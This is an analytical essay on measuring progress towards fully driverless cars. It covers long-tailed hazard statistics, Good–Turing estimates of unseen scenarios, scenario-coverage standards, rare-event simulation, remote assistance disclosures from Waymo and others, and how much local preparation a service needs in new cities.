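|---|---|---|
| Miles between hazards at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average meetings with each kind | 10 | 0.01 |
| Chance that a given kind is still unmet | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Miles between hazards at the end | 220 million | 10,100 |

The short-tailed road is nearly solved. On the long-tailed road, the engineers have fixed about 1,000 kinds of hazard, ten times as many as the short-tailed road had in total, but the car is barely safer. Removing 90% of the danger there would take 2.3 billion miles of driving, or 11 years at Waymo's rate of 4 million miles a week.

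Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, used distances a hundred times longer. In its long-tailed case, a billion miles of testing lowers the rate of surprises from one per million miles to one per 1.01 million. His *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces a paper on the same argument, warns that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them.

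The example shows what a long tail would do, but not that real roads have one. Koopman himself put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide, though he is more confident in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. There he writes that someone who studied a million Powerball tickets would probably not find a single million-dollar prize, and that severe crashes are rare in the same way. Real roads must have some hazards of both sorts, so the useful question is how much of the danger comes from each.

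### Telling the roads apart

After 100,000 miles, a car has met about ten hazards on each road, nearly all of them different, so the two roads look alike. After a million miles it has met about 100 on each, and the records differ. On the long-tailed road, almost every hazard is still of a kind that has turned up only once. On the short-tailed road, about 37 kinds have turned up once, 26 more than once, and 37 not at all.

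Repeats are the clue, and a formula known as the Good–Turing estimate makes use of them:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds that have turned up exactly once ÷ number of events

For the short-tailed road this gives 37 ÷ 100, or 37%, which is correct because the 37 missing kinds make up 37% of the hazards. For the long-tailed road it gives about 100%, close to the true figure of 99.9%. A million miles are therefore enough to tell the two roads apart, although solving the long-tailed one would take billions of miles.

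I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher during the Second World War, according to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022). If any event in the record had come last, it would have been new only if no other event of its kind had been recorded. The share of events that are the only one of their kind therefore estimates how often new kinds are still appearing.

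A company could apply the formula to its own records. Suppose its cars have logged 2,000 unusual events of 600 kinds, and 240 of those kinds have occurred only once. The next unusual event has a 240 ÷ 2,000 = 12% chance of being a new kind. If the cars meet an unusual event every 10,000 miles, they meet a new kind about every 83,000 miles. A fleet the size of Waymo's would meet about 48 new kinds a week.

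The company's record has 88% coverage, but the share of kinds of situation it has met is lower, because coverage weights each kind by how often it occurs. If 90 kinds have turned up exactly twice, a lower bound that ecologists use for counting species is 240² ÷ (2 × 90) = 320 kinds still missing. The company has then met at most 65% of the kinds. The missing ones are rare but could still be harmful, since neither formula accounts for how severe an event would be.

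A car may also need to meet a kind of event more than once to learn from it. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains that Good and Turing's method extends to kinds seen any given number of times. The chance that the next event belongs to a kind seen once is 2 × 90 ÷ 2,000, or 9%. Adding the chance of an unseen kind gives a 21% chance that the company has met the next event's kind at most once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes using a threshold like this to judge machine learning systems before deployment. It applies the idea to sensing devices rather than cars, but the idea suits driving well.

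The formula has two weaknesses that matter for cars. The first is that the record has to include every encounter, whether the car handled it well or badly. If a company logged only failures and fixed each one immediately, no kind of situation would appear twice, and the formula would always give 100%, even on the short-tailed road.

The estimate also assumes that the events are independent draws from the same conditions. Cars that drive the same streets every day keep meeting the same oddities, which makes the record look more complete than it is. *Forking* (2026), a study of overfitting in language models, tested an estimate of this type on text. The estimate closely followed the pattern of new word sequences but came to only 86% to 94% of their true frequency. An error of that size would raise the company's 12% to at most 14%, which is tolerable. Moving from Phoenix to Denver would cause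 a far larger error, because a record of Phoenix contains no information about how many new things Denver has.

### Estimates from driving data

Researchers have applied several methods of this family to driving, though none appears to have published an estimate for a driverless fleet.

In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat the problem like collecting football stickers, where the question is how many packets someone has to open before the album is probably full. They sort recorded driving into types, such as a lane change or emergency braking, and count how often each occurs. Then they add an imaginary type that nobody has seen, with a probability they choose, and simulate random draws until every type has turned up. If the real record is already longer than the simulated one and contains nothing new, they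 conclude that the list is complete for types at least as common as the imaginary one.

In one of their examples, a record of 50,000 motorway scenarios contains 45 types. To be 99% sure of having seen every type that makes up at least one scenario in 10,000, a company needs 46,561 scenarios, so the record is long enough. For types that make up at least one in 100,000, it needs 512,982, more than ten times as many as the record contains.

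The number of known types made almost no difference to the number of scenarios needed. At a probability of one in 1,000 and 95% confidence, 2,991 scenarios were needed with 15 known types and 3,001 with 45. Both are close to the 3,000 given by the rule for clean drives (3 divided by the probability), because when the imaginary type is much rarer than all the others, the sticker problem reduces to waiting for that one type. The exception was a city-driving distribution with 15 known types that were themselves very rare. It required about 46,000 scenarios, because the known types took that long to collect.

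The confidence levels are less reassuring than they seem. If a car passes through ten scenarios a mile, 50,000 scenarios are only 5,000 miles of driving, and a type that makes up one in 10,000 occurs about every 1,000 miles. By comparison, to be 99% sure of meeting one particular hazard that occurs once per billion miles, a company would have to drive 4.6 billion miles. Hauer and colleagues also invented three of their four distributions. They took the fourth from American government data that researchers had sorted by hand into six types, and they admit that data sorted this way can't reveal new types.

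The method needs a guess at the probability of the unseen type, which Stefano Celin's master's thesis, *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios* (2019), tries to avoid. Celin worked with TNO, the Dutch institute where Braat and colleagues later developed their competence score. He took three formulas that biologists use to estimate the number of species from a sample and applied them to motorway scenes, classified by the positions of the vehicles around the car. Before applying them to the whole database, he checked them on a part for which he knew the right answer. A fleet operator could usefully copy this check by hiding some known kinds of event and seeing whether its estimate accounts for them. But the possible arrangements of vehicles form a closed list, so a mattress on the road would not add a new class, however many hours of data Celin had.

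TNO researchers have also asked whether a company has seen enough variety within each kind. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, de Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019) divide completeness into three questions: whether the data contain every class of scenario, every scenario within a class, and every form of the activities, such as braking, that make up scenarios. Their method addresses only the third question. It estimates how far the recorded distribution of, say, braking manoeuvres is likely to be from the true one, and the expected error shrinks as the data grow. The estimate correctly tracked the error on artificial data with a known distribution, and they then applied the method to a small set of real driving data. A company could score very well on this measure and still have no record of a whole class of scenario.

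The timing of discoveries gives another estimate. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (2025), a report by the German reliability consultancy JHP on its part in a joint research project, describes logging when test cars meet each new scenario. If discoveries become rarer, a model from reliability engineering can estimate how often unknown scenarios still occur. In that model, the number of discoveries after t hours is λtᵝ, where λ and β are fitted to the data. Suppose the cars find 100 scenarios in the first 1,000 hours and 200 in 4,000 hours. Then β is 0.5, and the current rate is half the average so far, or one new scenario every 40 hours. On the long-tailed road, β would stay close to 1 for hundreds of millions of miles. JHP considers its goal fully achieved, but its report doesn't give the estimate for any real operating domain.

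### Checking against a list

Regulators and standards bodies mostly start from lists of scenarios instead. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the main standard for hazards that arise when a system is working as designed, has one clause on known scenarios and another on unknown ones. It sorts scenarios into four groups by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the aim is to shrink the group that is both unknown and hazardous.

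The standard requires a company to show that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios "meets the acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence", as quoted in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024). But *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a research review, points out that the standard does not specify how many hazardous scenarios are acceptable or how probable they may be. The standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk and leaves the choice open. On roads with a long tail of rare hazards, every method might be too expensive. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that finding enough of the unknown hazards could be economically infeasible, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough.

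United Nations rules for automated lane keeping are narrower. The system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". TNO's *StreetWise Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) proposes a numerical meaning for "foreseeable". An official picks a frequency below which scenarios no longer count, and then

scenarios of this kind per hour × share outside the tested range = that frequency

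If cars cut in twice an hour and only one scenario per 10,000 hours may fall outside the tests, the tests must cover all but the most extreme of every 20,000 cut-ins. TNO illustrates its method for estimating risk with at most 60 hours of data, which would contain at most 120 cut-ins at that rate. It therefore suggests extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that extrapolates from the most extreme observed values to more extreme ones. This can work for a quantity such as the gap between two cars, but it can't predict a kind of scenario that isn't on the list.

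A catalogue of scenarios can make the data look better covered than they are. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), which tests four measures on recordings of German motorway traffic, distinguishes coverage of the operating domain from coverage of the data. It warns that coverage can be high while the scenarios leave out relevant details that the cameras recorded. For example, if the catalogue has no entry for a pedestrian on the hard shoulder, a measure based on the catalogue won't count that as a gap, even when the cameras recorded one.

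The score of Braat and colleagues relies on counting examples, which can mislead because they take a snapshot every half a second. If 2,000 examples count as enough, about 17 minutes of similar driving would do, even on one street in one afternoon. Their program labels a scene "unknown" when it fits none of the nine patterns, and a count of those scenes would be a simple warning sign.

### Making rare events common in simulation

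Engineers can also produce rare events instead of waiting for them. Dangerous situations are so rare that road testing is a very inefficient way to study them. O'Malley (2023) calls this the "curse of rarity" in the thesis *A Scenario-Based Test Selection and Scoring Methodology*, and credits the term to the researchers Liu and Feng. A University of Michigan team (2023) trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves around the car under test. The university reports that this cuts the test miles a company needs by 99.99%.

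Engineers can measure a rare risk in far fewer miles by making the event more common in simulation, then dividing the resulting crash rate by the same factor. Suppose real drivers make a certain dangerous cut-in once every 100,000 miles, and simulated drivers make it every ten miles, which is 10,000 times as often. Ten thousand simulated miles then contain 1,000 cut-ins, as many as in 100 million real miles. If the car crashes in five of them, its crash rate is 0.5% per cut-in, or one crash from this cause per 20 million real miles.

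The speedup from concentrating on risky cases depends on the method and what it is compared to. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a whole driving system and found that this approach was 2 to 20 times as fast as choosing simulated cases at random.

The last step of the calculation needs the real frequency of the cut-in. If that frequency is five times higher than assumed, so is the crash rate. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) object that most existing methods depend on such probabilities, even though the driving data behind them are expensive to collect and often incomplete. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, add that current models often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates because they represent rare behaviour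 badly. They found that a simple curve with one or two parameters fits the rare extremes of both human and automated driving, which would help in estimating how often known manoeuvres become extreme.

Simulation therefore works well for hazards that engineers have already listed, and much less well for the rest. On the long-tailed road, engineers who have met 1,000 kinds of hazard could simulate each a million times, fix every fault, and still face 99% of the original danger. Waymo's warning about situations that nobody has thought of applies here, although a simulator can combine ordinary things in ways that no engineer had imagined. Koopman expects data from generative AI to help with some of these combinations, but doubts that it will be enough.

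### Who decides what counts as one kind

All these methods depend on somebody sorting events into kinds. The choice can matter more than the data. Take 1,000 invented records and sort them in three ways:

| How the company sorts its records | Kinds | Kinds that turned up once | Chance that the next event is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the 37 pre-crash types of the American road safety agency | 37 | 0 | 0% |
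| By type, weather, light and road layout | 400 | 150 | 15% |
| By all of these and what each person nearby is doing | 900 | 840 | 84% |

The cars, the roads and the events are the same in every row, so an operator that wanted to look nearly finished could use the top row, and a critic could use the bottom one. Sorting with a program doesn't remove this choice. Hauer and colleagues note that the number of types a program finds depends on how it measures the distance between two scenarios. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a review, similarly concludes that coverage by such programs is only as good as the features people chose beforehand.

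Russell Ong of iMerit, a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew (2026) that carmakers have learned to aim for about 99.997% rather than 99.9%. That is 33 times fewer misses, but like Karpathy's nines, the figure depends on the unit being counted.

The most defensible rule is to count two situations as the same kind if fixing the car's behaviour in one also fixes it in the other. Koopman's example shows why similar appearance is a poor test. Two scenes each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first, the person is resting a hand on the pole of a fixed sign, and the car should stop and then go when the way is clear. In the second, a construction worker is holding the sign on its pole, and the car should stay stopped until he turns the sign round.

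Under this rule, the kinds of situation depend on the car. O'Malley notes that vehicles with even slightly different software or hardware can have quite different sets of unsafe scenarios, and knows of no standard way to describe or quantify edge cases. So an outsider can't draw up one list for the whole industry. A regulator could still check a company's sorting by picking kinds the company marks as covered and testing the car on new examples of each. If the car fails half of the examples, the kinds are too broad.

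### From unseen to unsafe

The two roads rest on a pair of assumptions that real cars don't meet. The car fails at every kind of hazard it hasn't met, and never again at one it has. People get through situations they have never seen before, and a well-trained car sometimes can too. Its failure rate has two parts:

failures per mile = unusual events per mile × (share new × failure rate on new kinds + share familiar × failure rate on familiar kinds)

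Suppose the company with one unusual event per 10,000 miles, 12% of them new, has cars that mishandle 10% of the new events and 2% of the familiar ones. The cars then mishandle 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 0.0296 of all unusual events, which is one failure every 338,000 miles. About 60% of these failures come from situations the company already had on record, so even a perfect estimate of the unseen situations would not account for them.

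This also weakens the most pessimistic use of Koopman's argument. He thinks that catching enough edge cases is "easily a decade away", if anyone can do it at all, and that companies have admitted this by relying on remote assistants. But Waymo's low injury rate in five urban areas shows that its cars, remote assistants and caution together cope with the rare situations on those streets. Koopman would reply that the assistants are part of the reason, and he is right to ask whether a car can detect when it is in a situation it can't handle, because machine learning systems tend to be overconfident when they face something unfamiliar.

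### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and Waymo's cars have illegally passed such buses. A coverage estimate would not have revealed this problem. If Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, the 127 million miles they had driven by September 2025 would have included about 12,700 such encounters, and all of these formulas treat a kind of situation recorded thousands of times as thoroughly covered.

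Tech Brew likewise says that many robotaxi mishaps aren't edge cases, because the situations are relatively common. Koopman instead counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however often people meet it. His definition helps an engineer looking for the cause of a failure, but under it almost any failure counts as an edge case, since he holds that any mistake not due to faulty equipment shows that the car was under-trained.

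A finer list might have done better. Koopman distinguishes a stop sign that swings out from a bus from one folded against its side, and a crossing guard's raised paddle from one hanging loosely in the hand. A company that sorted its records by the position of the bus's sign, the road layout and the children nearby would have had fewer examples of each combination, and could have seen where it had little data. But someone would have had to think of those distinctions first, and could then have simply tested the car on them.

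Counting how often the cars broke the rule would have worked. If they had illegally passed even 1% of 12,700 buses, there would have been 127 violations, enough to notice. Crash data would have missed these violations unless a car hit someone, so the company needed a separate check of each encounter against the law.

The school bus problem also contradicts the assumption that meeting a hazard leads to a fix. According to a March 2026 Wired headline that Koopman cites, a school district tried to help Waymo train its cars, but it didn't work. He speculates that the cause may be the use of one network to learn the whole task, because unwanted behavior in such a network can be hard to trace to particular training data. If one fix in ten fails permanently, the short-tailed road never improves beyond one hazard per 100,000 miles, however complete the list of hazards becomes.

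### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco left several Waymos stopped in the streets at once. A large fleet will have encountered individual dark traffic lights before, so a record sorted by what each car encounters would have many examples. It was new for so many cars to encounter them at the same time.

Good and Turing's formula assumes that events are independent, but a power cut can cause many at once. Koopman, Kane and Black identified this problem in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019). They say that a company arguing it can fix each edge case before a similar one causes harm must account for "correlated activation of edge cases".

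The link matters most when cars share a limited resource, such as remote staff. If 1,000 cars each need two minutes of help once an hour, an average of 33 helpers are busy, so a company with 60 on duty has more than enough. But if a power cut makes all 1,000 cars ask at the same moment, those 60 people can clear only 30 requests a minute, and the last car waits 33 minutes, even though no car has met anything unfamiliar and every helper has done the job properly.

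A waiting car may also do harm without touching anyone. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that a vehicle that stops to avoid a crash can increase the risk to others by delaying emergency vehicles, and that the usual safety terms weren't written with such losses in mind. A catalogue of hazards that lists only ways to crash would omit a fire engine stuck behind stationary taxis.

An estimate could have given a warning if it had counted events that affect a whole city, such as power cuts, floods, earthquakes, phone network failures and street festivals. The sample would grow with years of service in each city, and extra cars would add almost nothing to it. By the rule for clean drives, if a type of disruption hasn't occurred in 15 cities with a year of service each, that only shows, with 95% confidence, that it strikes a city no more than once every five years on average. Most kinds of disruption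 would have turned up once or never in a record that short, so Good and Turing's formula would give a high chance that the next one would be of a new kind. The estimate wouldn't have shown that a power cut was coming, but it would have been a reason to rehearse a sudden rush of calls for help. Koopman urges companies to do this for hurricanes and earthquakes before they go through one.

Floods are a later example of trouble in known conditions, but their frequency may be easier to estimate. A reader of Koopman's essay remarked that while some Waymos got stuck in floodwater, several others had probably driven through shallower water without trouble. If so, Waymo could have counted those crossings as near misses and already had a set of depths from them. It might have been able to use the methods TNO proposes for extreme cut-ins to estimate how often its cars would meet water too deep to cross.

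No estimate removes the need to monitor the fleet after launch. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that uncertainty about an open world can never disappear entirely, so companies must monitor their cars in service and be ready, in severe cases, to ground them all until the problem is fixed. Airlines can ground aircraft by keeping them at the gate, but robotaxis driving through a city during a blackout must first find somewhere to stop, and they may be unable to drive there without help.

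## Checking what help and limits a service depends on, and how it does in new places

The help that Waymo's cars waited for during the San Francisco power cut comes from people in offices, some thousands of miles away. Every driverless service also depends on choices its passengers don't see, such as which streets the cars may use, how thoroughly engineers have mapped them, and when the weather is bad enough to stop. All of these contribute to a good safety record, so judging how close a car is to driving anywhere requires asking how well it would do with less help and fewer limits.

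### What a remote worker can and cannot do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask what their remote staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only offer information or advice, and that a truck that gets no answer will pull off the freeway by itself. Waymo gave the fullest account in its own reply. A typical exchange goes like this:

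1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, and sends a question. Until then nobody was watching it. It goes on making its own decisions while it waits, and Waymo reports that it settles the vast majority of questions before anyone answers.
2. Software passes the question to a free agent who has a certificate for that type of question. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines.
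3. The agent looks at live pictures from the car's outside cameras and replies within seconds. The easiest questions are about whether the car is empty or clean. For harder ones, the agent may suggest a path around an obstacle.
4. The car checks the advice against what its sensors show, and can reject or delay it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
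5. The agent returns to the pool and takes a question from another car.

Waymo's remote agents cannot steer, brake or accelerate a car, and they play no part in avoiding collisions. The closest Waymo comes to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained US team prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour. By February 2026 the team had used this only in training. If advice can't get a car moving, someone has to go out and collect it.

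Tesla allows its staff more control, including driving a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, according to its letter of March 2026. This is hard to reconcile with what a Tesla vice-president had told a Senate hearing seven weeks earlier. He said that nobody could reach the car's driving controls from outside the vehicle, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*.

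A car that can reject a remote agent's advice may still follow bad advice, as one Waymo did. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, federal investigators found that the car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave it wrong information.

Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That is the right question for a regulator deciding whether to allow a service. Judging progress towards Level 5 also requires knowing how often the car would have got stuck or made a mistake without the assistant.

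### What companies have disclosed

The best-known figures are from Cruise. In November 2023, ten days after California suspended the company, The New York Times reported that Cruise employed about 1.5 operations workers per car and that its staff had to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise replied that a car was in contact with a remote assistant for only 2% to 4% of its time on the road, that cars often requested help before it was clear they needed it, and that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars.

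The two accounts are compatible. The figure of 1.5 workers includes many people who never responded to requests from cars. A car that averages 10 miles an hour takes 24 minutes to drive four miles, so it could request help every four miles and still be helped only 3% of the time, if each request took about 43 seconds.

In 2026 all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often people help their cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility, which runs shuttles, argued that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could mislead. Motional, a robotaxi developer, gave a share instead of a rate: unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. This drop doesn't show whether its cars need help less often. If every other kind of session stayed as common as before, the overall rate fell by about 89%, but if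 the overall rate stayed the same, the other kinds became about nine times as common.

Hubbard's partial figure for Waymo in California is 161,824 stops between July and September 2026 in which the company's remote staff helped a car. That is one every 206 miles, and about four for every 100 rides.

Waymo's reported rate of needing help is 40 to 80 times lower than Cruise's was, but the two figures probably measure different things. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), collects data on "stoppage events", in which a car has stopped and cannot continue without outside help. Its fleet totals include those lasting 30 seconds or more. If Hubbard's figure follows that definition, it leaves out every question that an agent answered in ten seconds or while the car was moving, whereas Cruise's figure included quick answers.

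### From requests to staff

Staffing gives another way to estimate how often people help. The number of agents busy at any moment is

agents busy = fleet miles per hour × requests per mile × minutes per request ÷ 60

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Together the cars drove over 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles each hour on average. If they stopped for help everywhere as often as they do in California, they would stop about 118 times an hour. If each stop took an agent two minutes, fewer than four agents would be busy on average.

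Waymo has 70 agents, far more than it would need to answer only the questions in the public count. Some of the extra agents cover busy hours, and some deal with collisions, the police and tow trucks. But the gap is large enough to suggest that agents spend much of their time on questions that the public count leaves out. If all 70 worked without a break and took 30 seconds per question, they could answer at most 8,400 an hour, or one for every three miles the fleet drives. So an agent answers a question from a Waymo somewhere between every three miles and every 200 miles. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but nobody outside the company can narrow it much.

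### How a company can change its rate

Even an exact rate would be hard to interpret, because the company decides how unsure a car must be before it asks. Suppose that in every 1,000 miles a car meets 100 situations that leave it in some doubt:

- in 80 of them, its own choice would be right 999 times in 1,000;
- in 15, it would be right 99 times in 100;
- in 5, it would be right nine times in ten.

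Suppose too that the agents are always right and take one minute per request, and that 1,000 cars are on the road at 14 miles an hour. The company can choose among three settings:

| The car asks in | Miles per request | Agents busy | Miles per wrong choice by the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 situations | 10 | 23 | None |
| The 20 least certain | 50 | 5 | 12,500 |
| The 5 least certain | 200 | 1 | 4,300 |

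The software drives equally well in every row. A company that moved from the top row to the bottom one could announce that its cars needed help 20 times less often and that it had cut its remote staff by 95%, even though its cars were making more mistakes. A fall in requests is evidence of progress only if mistakes have not risen. Waymo told Markey that its rate of requests per mile had fallen materially over time. That may well be true, but outsiders can't tell how much of the fall came from better driving without knowing the company's rule for when cars ask for help.

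Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm before they cross. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). At about 5 p.m., however, requests began to arrive faster than agents could answer them, and cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

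Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos drove in the blacked-out area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo points out that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic. In more than 96% of the 1,593 stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest. The city's transport agency (SFMTA) and other local agencies reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

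Waymo has since added a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars send fewer requests about dark signals. This is sensible, but it lets one instruction from a person replace thousands of separate confirmations. The request rate in the next power cut will therefore be much lower, even though the cars still rely on someone to tell them what is happening.

The delays that worried Markey's staff were much shorter. Signals between car and agent took an average of between 100 and 300 milliseconds, depending on the figure they compared. Research they cite suggests that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, which matters for a company that steers cars from an office. For a car that waits for advice, it matters far more whether an agent is free. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its agents are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary, so a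 limit on staff can reduce the number of rides.

### Maps, excluded streets and weather

Waymo's staff drive the streets of a new area and record its lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings in a detailed three-dimensional map. The cars later compare what they sense with this map. A system that needs such a map could still reach Level 5, because a company could in principle map a whole country and keep the map up to date. The important measure is how much worse the car drives when its map is missing or wrong, but no company publishes it.

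Roadworks test how much a service depends on its maps, because they can change a street before the map is updated. In November 2026 California called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. It had used them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Outsiders don't know whether out-of-date maps played any part, but the episode shows how quickly a service's domain can shrink.

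The official description of a domain shows little of this. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) describes the domain that California's Department of Motor Vehicles has approved, which covers all types of road including freeways, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The only weather it rules out is widespread snow or ice on the road. But Waymo reserves the right to restrict its cars at certain times of day, around certain road features or in certain weather, as it sees fit. The service passengers get can therefore be narrower than the approved domain, and can change from one hour to the next.

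Refusals are the most direct measure of that limit. Waymo fulfilled between 95.0% and 95.9% of trip requests in California in every quarter of 2025, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. In the fourth quarter, it left about 175,000 of 3.9 million requests unfulfilled. These figures don't show what share of all Californians' trips Waymo can make, since people who know that the cars don't go to their town don't request rides. Some unfulfilled requests also probably failed because no car was free.

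An outsider could do better without the company's help. A regional travel survey records where real trips started and ended, and at what hour. A researcher could pick 1,000 of these trips at random, enter each one in the app at the hour it was made, and note whether the service accepted it and how long the ride would take. The ride time matters because a service that can't use freeways may accept a 15-mile trip but take an hour to complete it.

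The share of snowy hours in which a service stayed open is a more useful figure than the share of the year it lost to weather. Suppose that a service in Denver closes for ten snowstorms of 18 hours each. It has lost 180 hours, only 2% of the year, but those may be nearly all the hours in which it could have driven on fresh snow.

Little of this information is public:

| Number | What it would tell an outsider | What is public |
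|---|---|---|
| Requests for help per mile | How often the car is in doubt, given the company's rule for asking | Waymo's stops for help in California, 4.9 per 1,000 miles |
| Cars per remote worker | An upper limit on how much help each car gets | Waymo's figures for February 2026, about 43 |
| Share of a city's trips refused | How much of local driving the service covers | Only the share of requests that Waymo left unfulfilled in California, about 4% to 5% |
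| Hours lost to weather | Which conditions the company avoids | Nothing systematic |

In San Francisco, even basic data have become scarcer. The county transport authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (SFCTA, 2025) notes that Waymo stopped disclosing its number of local trips in 2025, and that companies have redacted much of what they now report to the state. The authority proposes permits in five stages, in which a company would have to meet standards on collisions, unplanned stops and retrievals before it could run more cars in more places, at more hours and in worse weather. The authority had to use made-up data to try out the scheme.

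### Arriving in a new city

A Level 5 car would need no local preparation. Someone could unload it in a town that its makers had never visited, and it would drive there about as well as at home. The preparation that a system still needs is therefore a measure of how far it is from Level 5, and it comes in three forms:

- the drop in performance when the system first arrives somewhere;
- the local miles and months that it needs before the company removes the driver;
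- the change in that cost from one city to the next.

The drop in performance when a system enters a new place is a practical stand-in for Chollet's generalisation difficulty, which nobody can calculate exactly. For example, a system might make a serious error every 20,000 miles at home but every 2,000 miles in its first weeks in a new city, a tenfold drop in the distance between errors. It might then need 100,000 local miles to return to its usual rate.

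The total mileage a company needs depends heavily on whether each new city takes fewer miles than the last. The United States has nearly 400 metropolitan areas. If each one takes 100,000 miles, together they take about 40 million, not counting small towns and country roads. If each city takes half as many miles as the one before, the total is 100,000 + 50,000 + 25,000 and so on, which never exceeds 200,000 however many cities follow. After four or five cities, a company would know which trend it was seeing. A constant mileage per city would confirm Bouchard's suspicion that Waymo solves driving one street at a time, and a steep fall would refute it.

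Waymo argues that its technology is "highly transferable to new environments", but it also completes what it calls a thorough validation in each new area before it runs cars there without a driver. It doesn't publish how many local miles that takes. The nearest public substitute is the time between its announcement that it was coming to a city and its first driverless rides for the public:

| Area | Announcement | First public driverless rides | Months |
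|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | October 2022 | March 2024 | 17 |
| Austin | August 2023 | March 2025 | 19 |
| Miami | December 2024 | January 2026 | 13 |
| Denver | September 2025 | September 2026 | 12 |
| San Diego | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 |
| Tampa | November 2025 | September 2026 | 10 |

The time from announcement to opening has fallen by almost half. Waymo also opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on the same day (Herger, 2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*), so it can now prepare several cities at once. This is some evidence against Bouchard, but the time depends on more than how much local driving each city needs. Local work can start before the announcement, as in Austin, where Waymo's engineers had driven as early as 2015. Waymo has also had more money and staff in recent years, which could shorten the wait even if each city needed as many local miles as ever.

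Regulators can lengthen the time a service takes to open in a new city. Waymo asked the CPUC on 28 January 2026 to approve a larger territory that included San Diego, and CPUC (2026) approved it on 14 August. The service opened there 18 days later. For at least six and a half of the ten months San Diego took, the cars couldn't have carried paying passengers without a driver, however well they drove.

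A company also has to keep working on a city after opening service there. Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the company expands to more cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). A company that removes its drivers sooner may be leaving more of the learning until after the launch, so the number of local miles before launch is informative only alongside the failure rate in the first months of service.

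### Driving without local preparation

Other companies start instead with a system that drives almost anywhere while a person watches. Wayve, a London company whose software doesn't use detailed maps, reported driving in 90 cities in 90 days in 2025. It also reported that its system did about as well in the United States as in Britain after eight weeks of collecting about 500 hours of American driving, or only 10,000 miles at 20 miles an hour.

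If adapting to a new country takes that little, this is the most encouraging result of its kind. But Wayve ran the tests and defined success, and its cars had a person at the wheel. Matching the system's performance at home is also easier when it still needs a supervisor there. The errors that stop a company removing the driver may occur once in 100,000 miles, so a 10,000-mile test is too short to detect a change in their rate.

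Tesla's customers test its software in unprepared places every day, as Moss and Roy did on their coast-to-coast drives. If volunteers recorded where each disengagement happened, the tracker could compare an owner's first 100 miles in an unfamiliar city with the same owner's driving near home, on the same software version. This would remove some of the effect of differences in caution between owners. However, owners may take over sooner in an unfamiliar city, which would make any drop in performance look larger than it is.

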